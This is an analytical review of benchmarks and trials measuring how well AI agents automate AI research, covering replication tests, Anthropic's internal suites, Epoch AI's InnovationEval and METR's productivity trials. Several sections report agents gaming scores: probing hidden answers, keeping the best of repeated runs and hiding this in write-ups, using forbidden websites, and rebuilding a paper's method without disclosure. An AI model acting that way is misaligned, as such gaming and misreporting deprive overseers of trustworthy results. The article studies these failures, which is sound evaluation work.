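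People don't always succeed at this either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort published in 2019 that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. Those were different papers, but the figure gives some idea of how far the agents' 15% falls below what a persistent human can do.

RECLAIM also shows that partial credit can exaggerate differences in how often agents fully succeed. On papers where the agent had to train the model, the share of attempts with at least a partial result ranged from 27% for the weakest agent to 70% for Muse Spark 1.2, but full success ranged only from 15% to 27%. PaperBench gives partial credit, so the rise in its scores from 24% to 40% may overstate how much more often agents can replicate a whole paper.

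Other fields are no easier. On *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, the best model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average of 22%.

### Papers that models have already seen

The PaperBench papers date from 2024, and almost all of the authors' code is online. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were too old to have learned much from it, but warned that later models might have. They also caught agents using forbidden websites in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero, though blocking websites does not stop a model from using code it memorised in training.

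Some evidence suggests that familiarity with a paper helps agents replicate it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), agents had an hour and one GPU to replicate each paper. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but every agent did worse on more recent papers. The researchers suggest two explanations, which the results can't separate: the training data contain less about recent papers, and newer experiments need more computing power, which makes it harder to design a version that fits into an hour.

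RECLAIM reduces the problem by using papers from 2025, and Salunkhe and colleagues designed it to be rebuilt each year from new conference papers. The risk is lowest for papers without public code, because there was no code for a model to memorise. But agents' low scores on those papers don't measure leakage, since writing the code is also more work.

### From replication to original research

Siegel et al. and Anthropic both describe reproducing existing work as a prerequisite for original research. Researchers often have to rebuild an earlier method before they can improve on it, so an agent that can't do this would struggle with much ordinary machine-learning research. However, the paper being reproduced supplies the question, the method and the experiments, so an agent that can reproduce it may still be unable to choose a worthwhile question itself.

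The paper also gives the expected result, which makes mistakes much easier to find. One paper in RECLAIM reports that its method classifies satellite images with 79.42% accuracy, so an agent that gets 60% knows something is wrong and can keep looking for the bug. A researcher who gets 60% with a new method has to work out whether the code is faulty or the idea is bad. Agents often failed to use the published numbers. The most common error in RECLAIM, made in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part against them.

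## Tests that AI companies rerun on each new model

Scores on MLE-bench and CORE-Bench come from many teams using different models and scaffolds, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the models. AI companies can measure growth more cleanly by running the same test on each of their own models. They publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a new model and how the company tested it.

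A series like this is well suited to showing the shape of growth. If the tasks, tools and scoring stay the same, any change in the score comes from the model or from chance. A company that releases a model every two or three months also gets new results quickly, which helps to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the growth rate. A company that tests every release also records the models that do worse than their predecessors, whereas a developer can wait for a good score before submitting to a public leaderboard.

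The test conditions change, and outsiders can't rerun the tests to check. Anthropic found two faults in its own set-up in the first half of 2026. One limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even if they could handle a million. The other affected the test of training speed and was serious enough to change the apparent shape of growth.

### Anthropic's suite and its human marks

Anthropic listed six tasks in its first AI research suite when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Five of them still appeared in its results a year later:

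| Task | What the score measures | Score and equivalent human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic | Best speed-up | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | Average speed-up | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecast a series of measurements | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | Highest score | 12 = 4 hours |
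| Write a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run | Share of complex tests passed | 90% = 40 hours |

The right-hand column gives the human effort that Anthropic treats as equivalent to each score. Each equivalent is a single figure, while RE-Bench's human baseline comes from 71 timed attempts that show how much experts differ.

The marks are also very unevenly spaced. On the kernel task, the speed-up must increase fiftyfold to go from the one-hour mark to the eight-hour mark, but only by half to go from eight hours to forty. A model could therefore go from "a day's work" to "a week's work" with a fairly small improvement to its code.

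Anthropic built the suite for what it calls rule-out evaluations. If a model failed the tasks, Anthropic could be confident that the model lacked abilities needed to meaningfully speed up AI research. Google uses RE-Bench in much the same way.

### The training-speed series

The training task has the longest series of results. The model being tested gets code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run faster. For each trial, Anthropic divides the original training time by the fastest time the tested model achieved with all correctness tests passing, then averages the results of about 30 trials.

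Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, explains that past trials had run on several types of processor, so part of the measured speed-up depended on which machine a trial ran on. In June 2026 Anthropic reran the test on ten models, using a single type of processor. The table below gives seven of the results. The last column applies each speed-up to a script that originally took an hour.

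| Model | Released | Average speed-up | New running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3.95× | 15 min 11 s |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3.34× | 17 min 58 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 6.55× | 9 min 10 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.45× | 3 min 39 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.75× | 1 min 57 s |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 60.81× | 59 s |
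| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 69.61× | 52 s |

The doubling time between two releases is the number of days between them divided by the number of doublings:

doubling time = days / log₂(later speed-up / earlier speed-up)

headlessmode's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives release dates of 22 May 2025 for Opus 4 and 24 November 2025 for Opus 4.5, which are 186 days apart. The speed-up grew by a factor of 16.45 / 3.95, or 4.16, which is 2.06 doublings. The doubling time was therefore 186 / 2.06, or about 90 days. The same calculation for the later releases, with the values that Anthropic first published alongside the corrected ones, gives:

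| From | To | Days | Doubling time, first published values | Doubling time, corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | 186 | 75 days | 90 days |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 70 days | 81 days |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 61 | 100 days | 62 days |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | 63 | | 323 days |

The first published values were about 3×, 16.5×, 34× and 52×, and they suggested that growth slowed with Mythos Preview. The corrected values suggest that it sped up. Nothing about the models had changed, so anyone who had read a slowdown into the earlier figures would have been reading differences between processors. (In June Anthropic listed its earlier values for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as 30× and 42×, not 34× and 52×, which would make the apparent slowdown larger still.)

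From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, the corrected speed-up grew fifteenfold in 320 days, doubling every 81 days on average. Growth across the four main releases was close to exponential, with the rate rising slightly. METR found a similar doubling time of 89 days for the time horizon of models since 2024, although making code run twice as fast is a different achievement from completing tasks that are twice as long.

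The line looks less straight with the smaller releases included. Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4, so nearly all the growth between May and November 2025 happened in the last 111 days, with a doubling time of 48 days. Release dates are also an imperfect measure of timing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February, six weeks before the company announced the model. A six-week shift in one date matters a lot when releases are only two months apart.

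The last doubling time, 323 days, departs much further from the line. Mythos 5's code ran only 14% faster than Mythos Preview's. One interval isn't enough to tell whether progress at this kind of work has slowed or little is left to speed up in the code. For an hour-long script, the first fourfold speed-up saves 45 minutes, while the gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 saves about seven seconds.

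### Crossing the human mark

The speed-up passed Anthropic's 4× mark between Opus 4.1 (August 2025) and Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). This is true of both the original and the corrected values, although Opus 4 had already come within about 1% of the mark, with a corrected value of 3.95×. Two months after Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 reached four times the mark.

The speed-ups grew quickly both before and after models passed the human mark in autumn 2025, with no special change at the human level. A record of only whether each model beat that mark would show a sudden change instead. The speed-ups also don't support statements such as "a week of human work" for the later models, because Anthropic has no mark above 4× on this task. A person might need much more than fifteen times as long to reach 60× as to reach 4×, and a good engineer might never reach it.

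The average also depends on how long a model keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.64×, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 50.67×. Anthropic found in the transcripts that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further optimisation and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A model's average can therefore fall because it uses an ability less consistently, even if it still has that ability.

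### Did the other tasks show the same growth?

The other four tasks have shorter series, because Anthropic tabulated them together only from Opus 4.5 onwards:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× | 372× | 431× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.51 |
| Robot control score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 29.5 |
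| Compiler tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 70% | 85% |

Opus 4.6 nearly doubled the training speed-up of Opus 4.5 but did worse on three of these four tasks. Mythos Preview then improved on all of them. On forecasting and robot control, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview. Scores on those two tasks look like a single step, flat before and after the jump at Mythos Preview, whereas training speed had been climbing for several releases.

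Some of this step reflects a change in the kind of model. Mythos Preview was the first of a new class of Claude models, and the later Opus 4.7 scored lower than it on every task in the table and on training speed. Within the Opus line, the robot-control score rose much more gradually, from 19.5 to 21.0 to 24.7.

The kernel task is the least reliable guide. Opus 4.6 scored 190× in Anthropic's standard scaffold, below the eight-hour human mark, and 427× in an experimental one, above the forty-hour mark. The second score nearly equalled the 431× that Mythos 5 reached four months later in the standard scaffold. The apparent fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and the jump to Mythos Preview may therefore reflect how well each model worked in the standard scaffold more than its skill with kernels.

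The kernel score is also the best result of all attempts, so it varies more by chance than the training score, which is an average. In May 2025 Opus 4's best speed-up was 72.65×, according to *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of technical notes on the model, which is well over the one-hour mark and far short of the eight-hour mark. Growth since then has been large whichever scaffold is used, but the timing of the gains is uncertain.

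### The second suite

Scores on Anthropic's second suite, Internal suite 2, rose only slightly over three releases, from 0.604 for Opus 4.5 to 0.612 for Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Mythos Preview. The training speed-up grew 3.7-fold over the same releases.

Scores on the second suite rose quickly in the middle of 2025, then more slowly. *Primers • Claude 4* reports scores of 0.440 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.355 for Opus 4. The score rose by about 0.25 in the six months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and by less than 0.05 over the next four and a half months. Gains in training speed did not slow comparably until the middle of 2026.

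The two scores use different scales, so an 8% rise in one isn't necessarily a smaller improvement than a 270% rise in the other. Speeding up training is also a single kind of task, in which the model can time its code after every change and continue from the best version. A company that tracked only that task would have seen rapid, almost steady growth through April 2026, even though scores on the second suite nearly stopped rising at the end of 2025.

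Anthropic checks the transcripts of these tests and excludes attempts in which a model exploited the scoring.

### Why Anthropic stopped relying on the suite

In May 2025, the suites still provided good evidence that Opus 4 couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher. It scored 0.355 on Internal suite 2, far below the threshold of 0.6 that Anthropic had set in advance. It also solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard SWE-bench problems, fewer than the half it needed to pass.

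By April 2026, Mythos Preview had met every four-hour and eight-hour mark in the suite and two of the three forty-hour marks. It missed the third, on the compiler task, where it passed 77% of the complex tests and the mark was 90%. Mythos 5 came closer, with 85%. Failing one task is weak grounds for ruling out automated research, and Anthropic no longer counts the suite as evidence that its models are below the company's risk threshold.

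Anthropic's recent models all do so well on tasks with a maximum score that the results no longer distinguish one generation from the next, and the company has stopped reporting them. MMLU lost its usefulness in the same way. Tests of kernel speed and training speed have no fixed maximum and can still be used to rank the models, but they are saturated for Anthropic's original purpose because every recent model has passed the highest human mark. Harder marks would help, but someone would first have to find out what skilled people can achieve in several weeks.

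METR, an external evaluator, ran into the same limit when it tried to set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound. It judged the results to be roughly on trend, based partly on other evidence from Anthropic.

Anthropic now bases its decisions mainly on experience from daily use. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, based on talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders because the model does so well on formal tests. The company also uses its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, as evidence.

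The loss of the suite has made these decisions harder to check, because a fixed test with a threshold chosen in advance had made it possible to see when a model crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about each new model and then decides by feel. He thought most of the decisions were good but disagreed with the company's conclusion on automated research for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had reported less confidence in August 2026 than in earlier assessments, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

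### A training-speed test from outside

Anthropic didn't run the suite on Claude Mythos 5.1, so the training-speed series ends with Mythos 5. But METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a related problem, a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

METR found the result consistent with an above-trend increase in some abilities relevant to AI research. The result doesn't belong in the earlier series, because the task and the limits on the agent were different, but it is evidence that Claude models had not reached a ceiling in speeding up training by June 2026. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks like this one, in which case the gain may not extend far beyond such tasks.

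### Tests made from a company's own past problems

Anthropic has since built a test, CoBench, from problems that its engineers solved. The model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages, and has to work out the root cause of a problem that engineers were facing at the time. Another model then compares the answer with the cause that the engineers eventually found, which doesn't appear in the snapshot.

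CoBench is closer to ordinary work than the first suite. The agent has the same context as an employee, including irrelevant material, and sees no running score. But someone has already found the problem and decided it is worth solving, so CoBench covers only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

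CoBench scores don't always rise from one release to the next. Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 but slightly lower than Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. One possible reason for the lower score is that Mythos 5.1 carried out shorter investigations with the same token budget. On an earlier run of the test, Mythos 5 had scored somewhat below Mythos Preview.

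Anthropic has already added problems to CoBench and warns against comparing scores from different runs, so the benchmark can't yet show whether growth has been gradual. Scores still have room to rise, and CoBench could track growth over time if Anthropic keeps the problems the same or retests older models whenever it changes them, as it did for training speed.

OpenAI has similar tests of self-improvement, which it defines as a model's ability to help develop its successors. In one, a model must reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees made. In another, it answers questions based on obstacles that delayed OpenAI's past research. Reproducing a code change is mostly engineering, since an employee has already decided what the code should do. Explaining an obstacle requires more of the diagnosis that CoBench tests, and a model can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

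OpenAI also reruns public benchmarks, including the ten-paper version of PaperBench, but its PaperBench series covers only four months. In Anthropic's training-speed series, roughly steady growth became visible only after almost a year of releases, and the figures for individual releases were not comparable until after a correction to the hardware.

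## Open-ended research: experiments, judgement and whole projects

Anthropic has already chosen the problem and the measure of success when it asks a model to speed up a training script. In open-ended research, the agent also has to find the method, which means deciding which idea to try, which experiment would test it, whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug, and when to give up. Few tests cover these decisions, and most of those date from 2026.

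### Sakana's AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024, was an early attempt to automate a whole project. A language model followed a fixed sequence of steps. It proposed ideas, searched a database of papers to see whether they were new, edited a small training program that people had supplied, ran the experiments and wrote a conference-style paper. A language model then reviewed the paper. Each paper cost about $15.

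Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of the papers it wrote contained invented numbers. The system also classed micro-batching, a long-established way of processing training data in small portions, as new.

Sakana's second version, from April 2025, needed no starting program. It explored a tree of experiment variants, much as AIDE does in Kaggle competitions. Sakana's staff picked three of its papers and, with the organisers' consent, submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, but Sakana withdrew it before publication, as planned. The paper reported that a training technique had failed to help.

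Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard. Reviewers also don't normally rerun a paper's code. The result shows that an agent could write a passable workshop paper in 2025, but not how often it could do so without people picking the best ones.

### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

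In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a numerical score replaced reviewers. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small-scale version of this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot answers and predicts which one people would prefer. The strong model has to learn this from the weak model's labels, some of which are wrong.

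Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) defines success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

*W* is the weak teacher's score, *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and *S* is the strong model's score with only the teacher's help. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%.

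In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its predictions. After 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 in computing and model costs, the agents had recovered 97%.

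The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments. One of their simpler methods recovered 68% of the gap by training the strong model first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. A more elaborate method, which searched the strong model's internal activity for signs of the right answer, recovered 93%.

The comparison with the two researchers is loose. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours together, a seventh of the agents' total. They also adjusted existing methods, while the agents started with the code for those methods and could invent new ones.

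The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could raise their scores without improving their methods. Some trained many copies of a model with different random settings, kept the copy that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was very strict. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found cheating.

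New data provide a fairer test of the methods. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in a mathematics task and 47% in a coding task. The coding result was about double the best human-tuned one. These results are good evidence that the method has some general use. The agents' second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the results worse in coding.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, well below the record of 97%. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the record-setting method. The researchers suspect they failed to get a clear enough signal from the larger model, since they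 tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences.

### How much direction people supplied

People chose the problem, built the datasets and decided how to score the results. They also gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the human baseline did, which works out to less than 69% of the gap. A short list of suggestions therefore accounted for much of the final result.

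Agents given more detailed instructions, with a fixed sequence from idea to plan to code to full experiment, did worse than agents that had no set sequence. Agents free to choose their own steps tended to run a small test of an idea's main assumption before committing to a full training run, as a good researcher would.

Wen and colleagues question whether automated research needs "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas will work. If taste means only picking directions that turn out well, trying many varied ideas may be an adequate substitute. This argument depends on attempts being cheap and easy to score. Each training run in the project took less than two hours, and the server reported the result immediately. A company that can afford only one large training run can't try nine directions and keep the best.

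Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The project is strong evidence that, by early 2026, agents could find a method when they had a reliable score and could make many attempts, but much weaker evidence about research without such a score.

### Rediscovering a published invention

In a later test, agents also had to devise a new training method and had ample computing power, but the results were very different. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from this test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The model must match the improvement reported in a recent paper that it can't have seen in training, without reading the paper. The first paper used introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

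Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and left out gains from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. The part that worked seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

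Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's score varies around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. The agents' transcripts show that they recognised that selecting the best run would make their scores misleading. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups presented familiar ideas as new, a fault that Beel and colleagues had also found in the AI Scientist.

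These models did worse than the Opus 4.6 agents that recovered 97% of the gap in Anthropic's project. Because these models were newer, the two tests' very different standards are a more likely explanation than a lack of general ability. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had spent a week tuning old methods, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a published success.

The second comparison holds the agents to a high standard, because most new ideas in machine learning fail and researchers mainly publish the ones that work. Owen and Bye compare the agents with the paper, not with people working under the same limits, and a competent researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall short of SDPO. The 15% therefore doesn't mean an agent has 15% of a researcher's ability.

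Besides lacking ideas, agents struggled to make a method work even when they knew what it was, as in the tests of replication. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, attempted the same task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

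### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement one decision at a time. Its staff collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher went in a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.

Each tested model saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether that proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Anthropic reports that the judge preferred the model's proposal in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

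Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Similarly, a chess program tested only on positions where a grandmaster had blundered could often find a better move and still lose most of its games against the grandmaster.

Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a model wins 64% of the comparisons at detours and 20% at strong moves, its overall win rate is 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of moments that are detours. This rate reaches 50% when *d* is about 0.68, so the model would match the researchers overall only if they went off course about two-thirds of the time. The real break-even point is uncertain because both sets leave out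 moments when the researcher's choice was neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

The selection distorts the comparison between models less, because all of them faced the same 129 moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more wins. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The judge is a Claude model, so it may favour suggestions written in a familiar style. The 20% result shows that it doesn't always prefer the models' suggestions, but doesn't rule out a smaller bias. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice turned out, whereas nobody carried out the model's suggestion, and this weakness is harder to fix. A plan that looked sensible but would have failed within an hour would still count as a win.

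Mythos Preview also beat its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on a research task from unpublished machine-learning work, finding four of the five insights rather than two. Unpublished answers greatly reduce the risk of leakage. But a score out of five on a single task is very coarse, because each insight is worth 20 percentage points.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests models on whole pieces of work rather than single decisions. It gives them tasks that its staff do regularly and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. Only some of this work is machine-learning research, and the rest includes data analysis, writing and graphic design.

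In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of the time three tasks that people at Epoch AI had actually done. The agents failed all three. By October, Epoch AI had a larger test, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met an average of 65% of the items on the grading list (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

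The 65% figure may overstate how much of the job the models had done, because the remaining items may be the hardest and someone still has to find and repair the mistakes. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

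In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and limited how much text each could produce. It set the limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then treated the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up, raised the limit and rerun the test. A test that checked only for working code would have missed the mistake, because the code ran and produced data.

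Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap for an agent that has to judge its own results.

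No model passed any task, but Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered, so models will keep failing its test even as the amount of work they can do grows. Before the October report, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete acceptably in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre.

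The average scores are therefore more informative than the number of passes. They suggest a large gain for Anthropic's models, from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2, and no gain for OpenAI's, which averaged 65% in both rounds. This comparison holds only if the tasks and grading stayed the same, and two rounds a month apart can't establish a trend.

### A delay or a slower rate?

Agents are clearly worse at open-ended research than at engineering with a fixed goal. Forecasts of research automation depend on whether agents' judgement started lower but is improving as fast as their engineering skill, or is improving more slowly.

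Suppose engineering skill, on some common scale, rises by ten points every six months and stands at 60. If judgement follows the same path a year later, it stands at 40 now and will reach 60 in a year. If judgement instead rises from 40 by only five points every six months, it will take two years to reach 60, and engineering will have reached 100 by then. Today's scores are the same in both cases, so we can only distinguish them by measuring repeatedly.

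Anthropic leans towards the first view. It points out that language models once failed at explaining jokes and reasoning about what other people believe, and later became good at both. Research taste could be another such ability. Models improved on both the next-step test and the five-insight task within a few months, which is at least some evidence that their judgement is improving.

There is also reason to expect a slower rate. If reinforcement learning caused much of the recent progress in engineering, judgement may have benefited less, because a program can't easily check whether an experiment was worth running. Hong's results fit this view. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so ordinary benchmarks don't seem to measure everything this work requires. The missing ability may not be judgement,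 however, since the tasks also test design, writing and the use of unfamiliar tools.

The evidence that models improved is stronger than the evidence of how fast they improved. Scores on the next-step test rose 13 points in five months, while Anthropic's training speed-up grew 3.7-fold between the same two models. The two results are on different scales, so they can't be used to tell which ability grew faster. Owen and Bye believe that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have, but they report results only for recent ones.

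Anthropic argues that the answer may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare new ideas. People could then set the direction while agents did nearly everything else. This is plausible for work that can be scored reliably. It is less convincing where agents misreport their findings, as both agents did in InnovationEval, because people then have to check the experiments as well as choose them.

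Epoch AI plans to repeat InnovationEval, which could eventually provide the missing series. Each round will need a paper that the latest models haven't seen. SDPO was already unsuitable for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 by the time Epoch AI finished its write-up. Some inventions are also harder to match than others, so a higher score on the next paper could mean either that agents had become better researchers or that the invention was easier to find.

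## METR's productivity trials: how much AI speeds up experienced developers

Most engineers ask an agent for part of a project, wait for the result, then check and repair it. Tests in which an agent works alone leave out this human time, so they can't show how much time AI saves.

In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explained why a horizon doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't take over every task shorter than two hours, because some work is only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. If a better agent needs half as many corrections, its remaining mistakes will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Calculating the speed-up requires timing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking.

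A productivity trial directly measures how much time AI saves by timing people who work with and without it. The assignment has to be random because developers who can choose will use AI on tasks where they expect it to help, and those tasks already differ from the rest. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind on reproducing papers. METR's two trials covered the everyday work of experienced programmers, most of it general software rather than machine learning.

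### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the list came before the coin flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done.

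When AI was allowed, the developers could choose whether to use it. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

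Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The table below applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers' predictions of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and doing the work barely changed their minds. Someone who has just finished a task with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

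### Why AI slowed the developers down

Developers didn't have to use AI, so they could have avoided any slowdown by working without it. Becker and colleagues suggest that they kept using it because they overestimated how much it helped. Screen recordings show that when using AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the job by hand.

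AI slowed the developers more on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones. They complained that it lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange-looking line of code was still needed for old data. If outsiders needed at least five times as long, as contractors did on METR's own software, a task that took one of these developers two hours would take an outsider ten or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour, measured in outsiders' time, so the slowdown doesn't contradict METR's horizon results.

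Inexperience with the tools is a less likely explanation. AI slowed the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But with only 16 developers, comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence.

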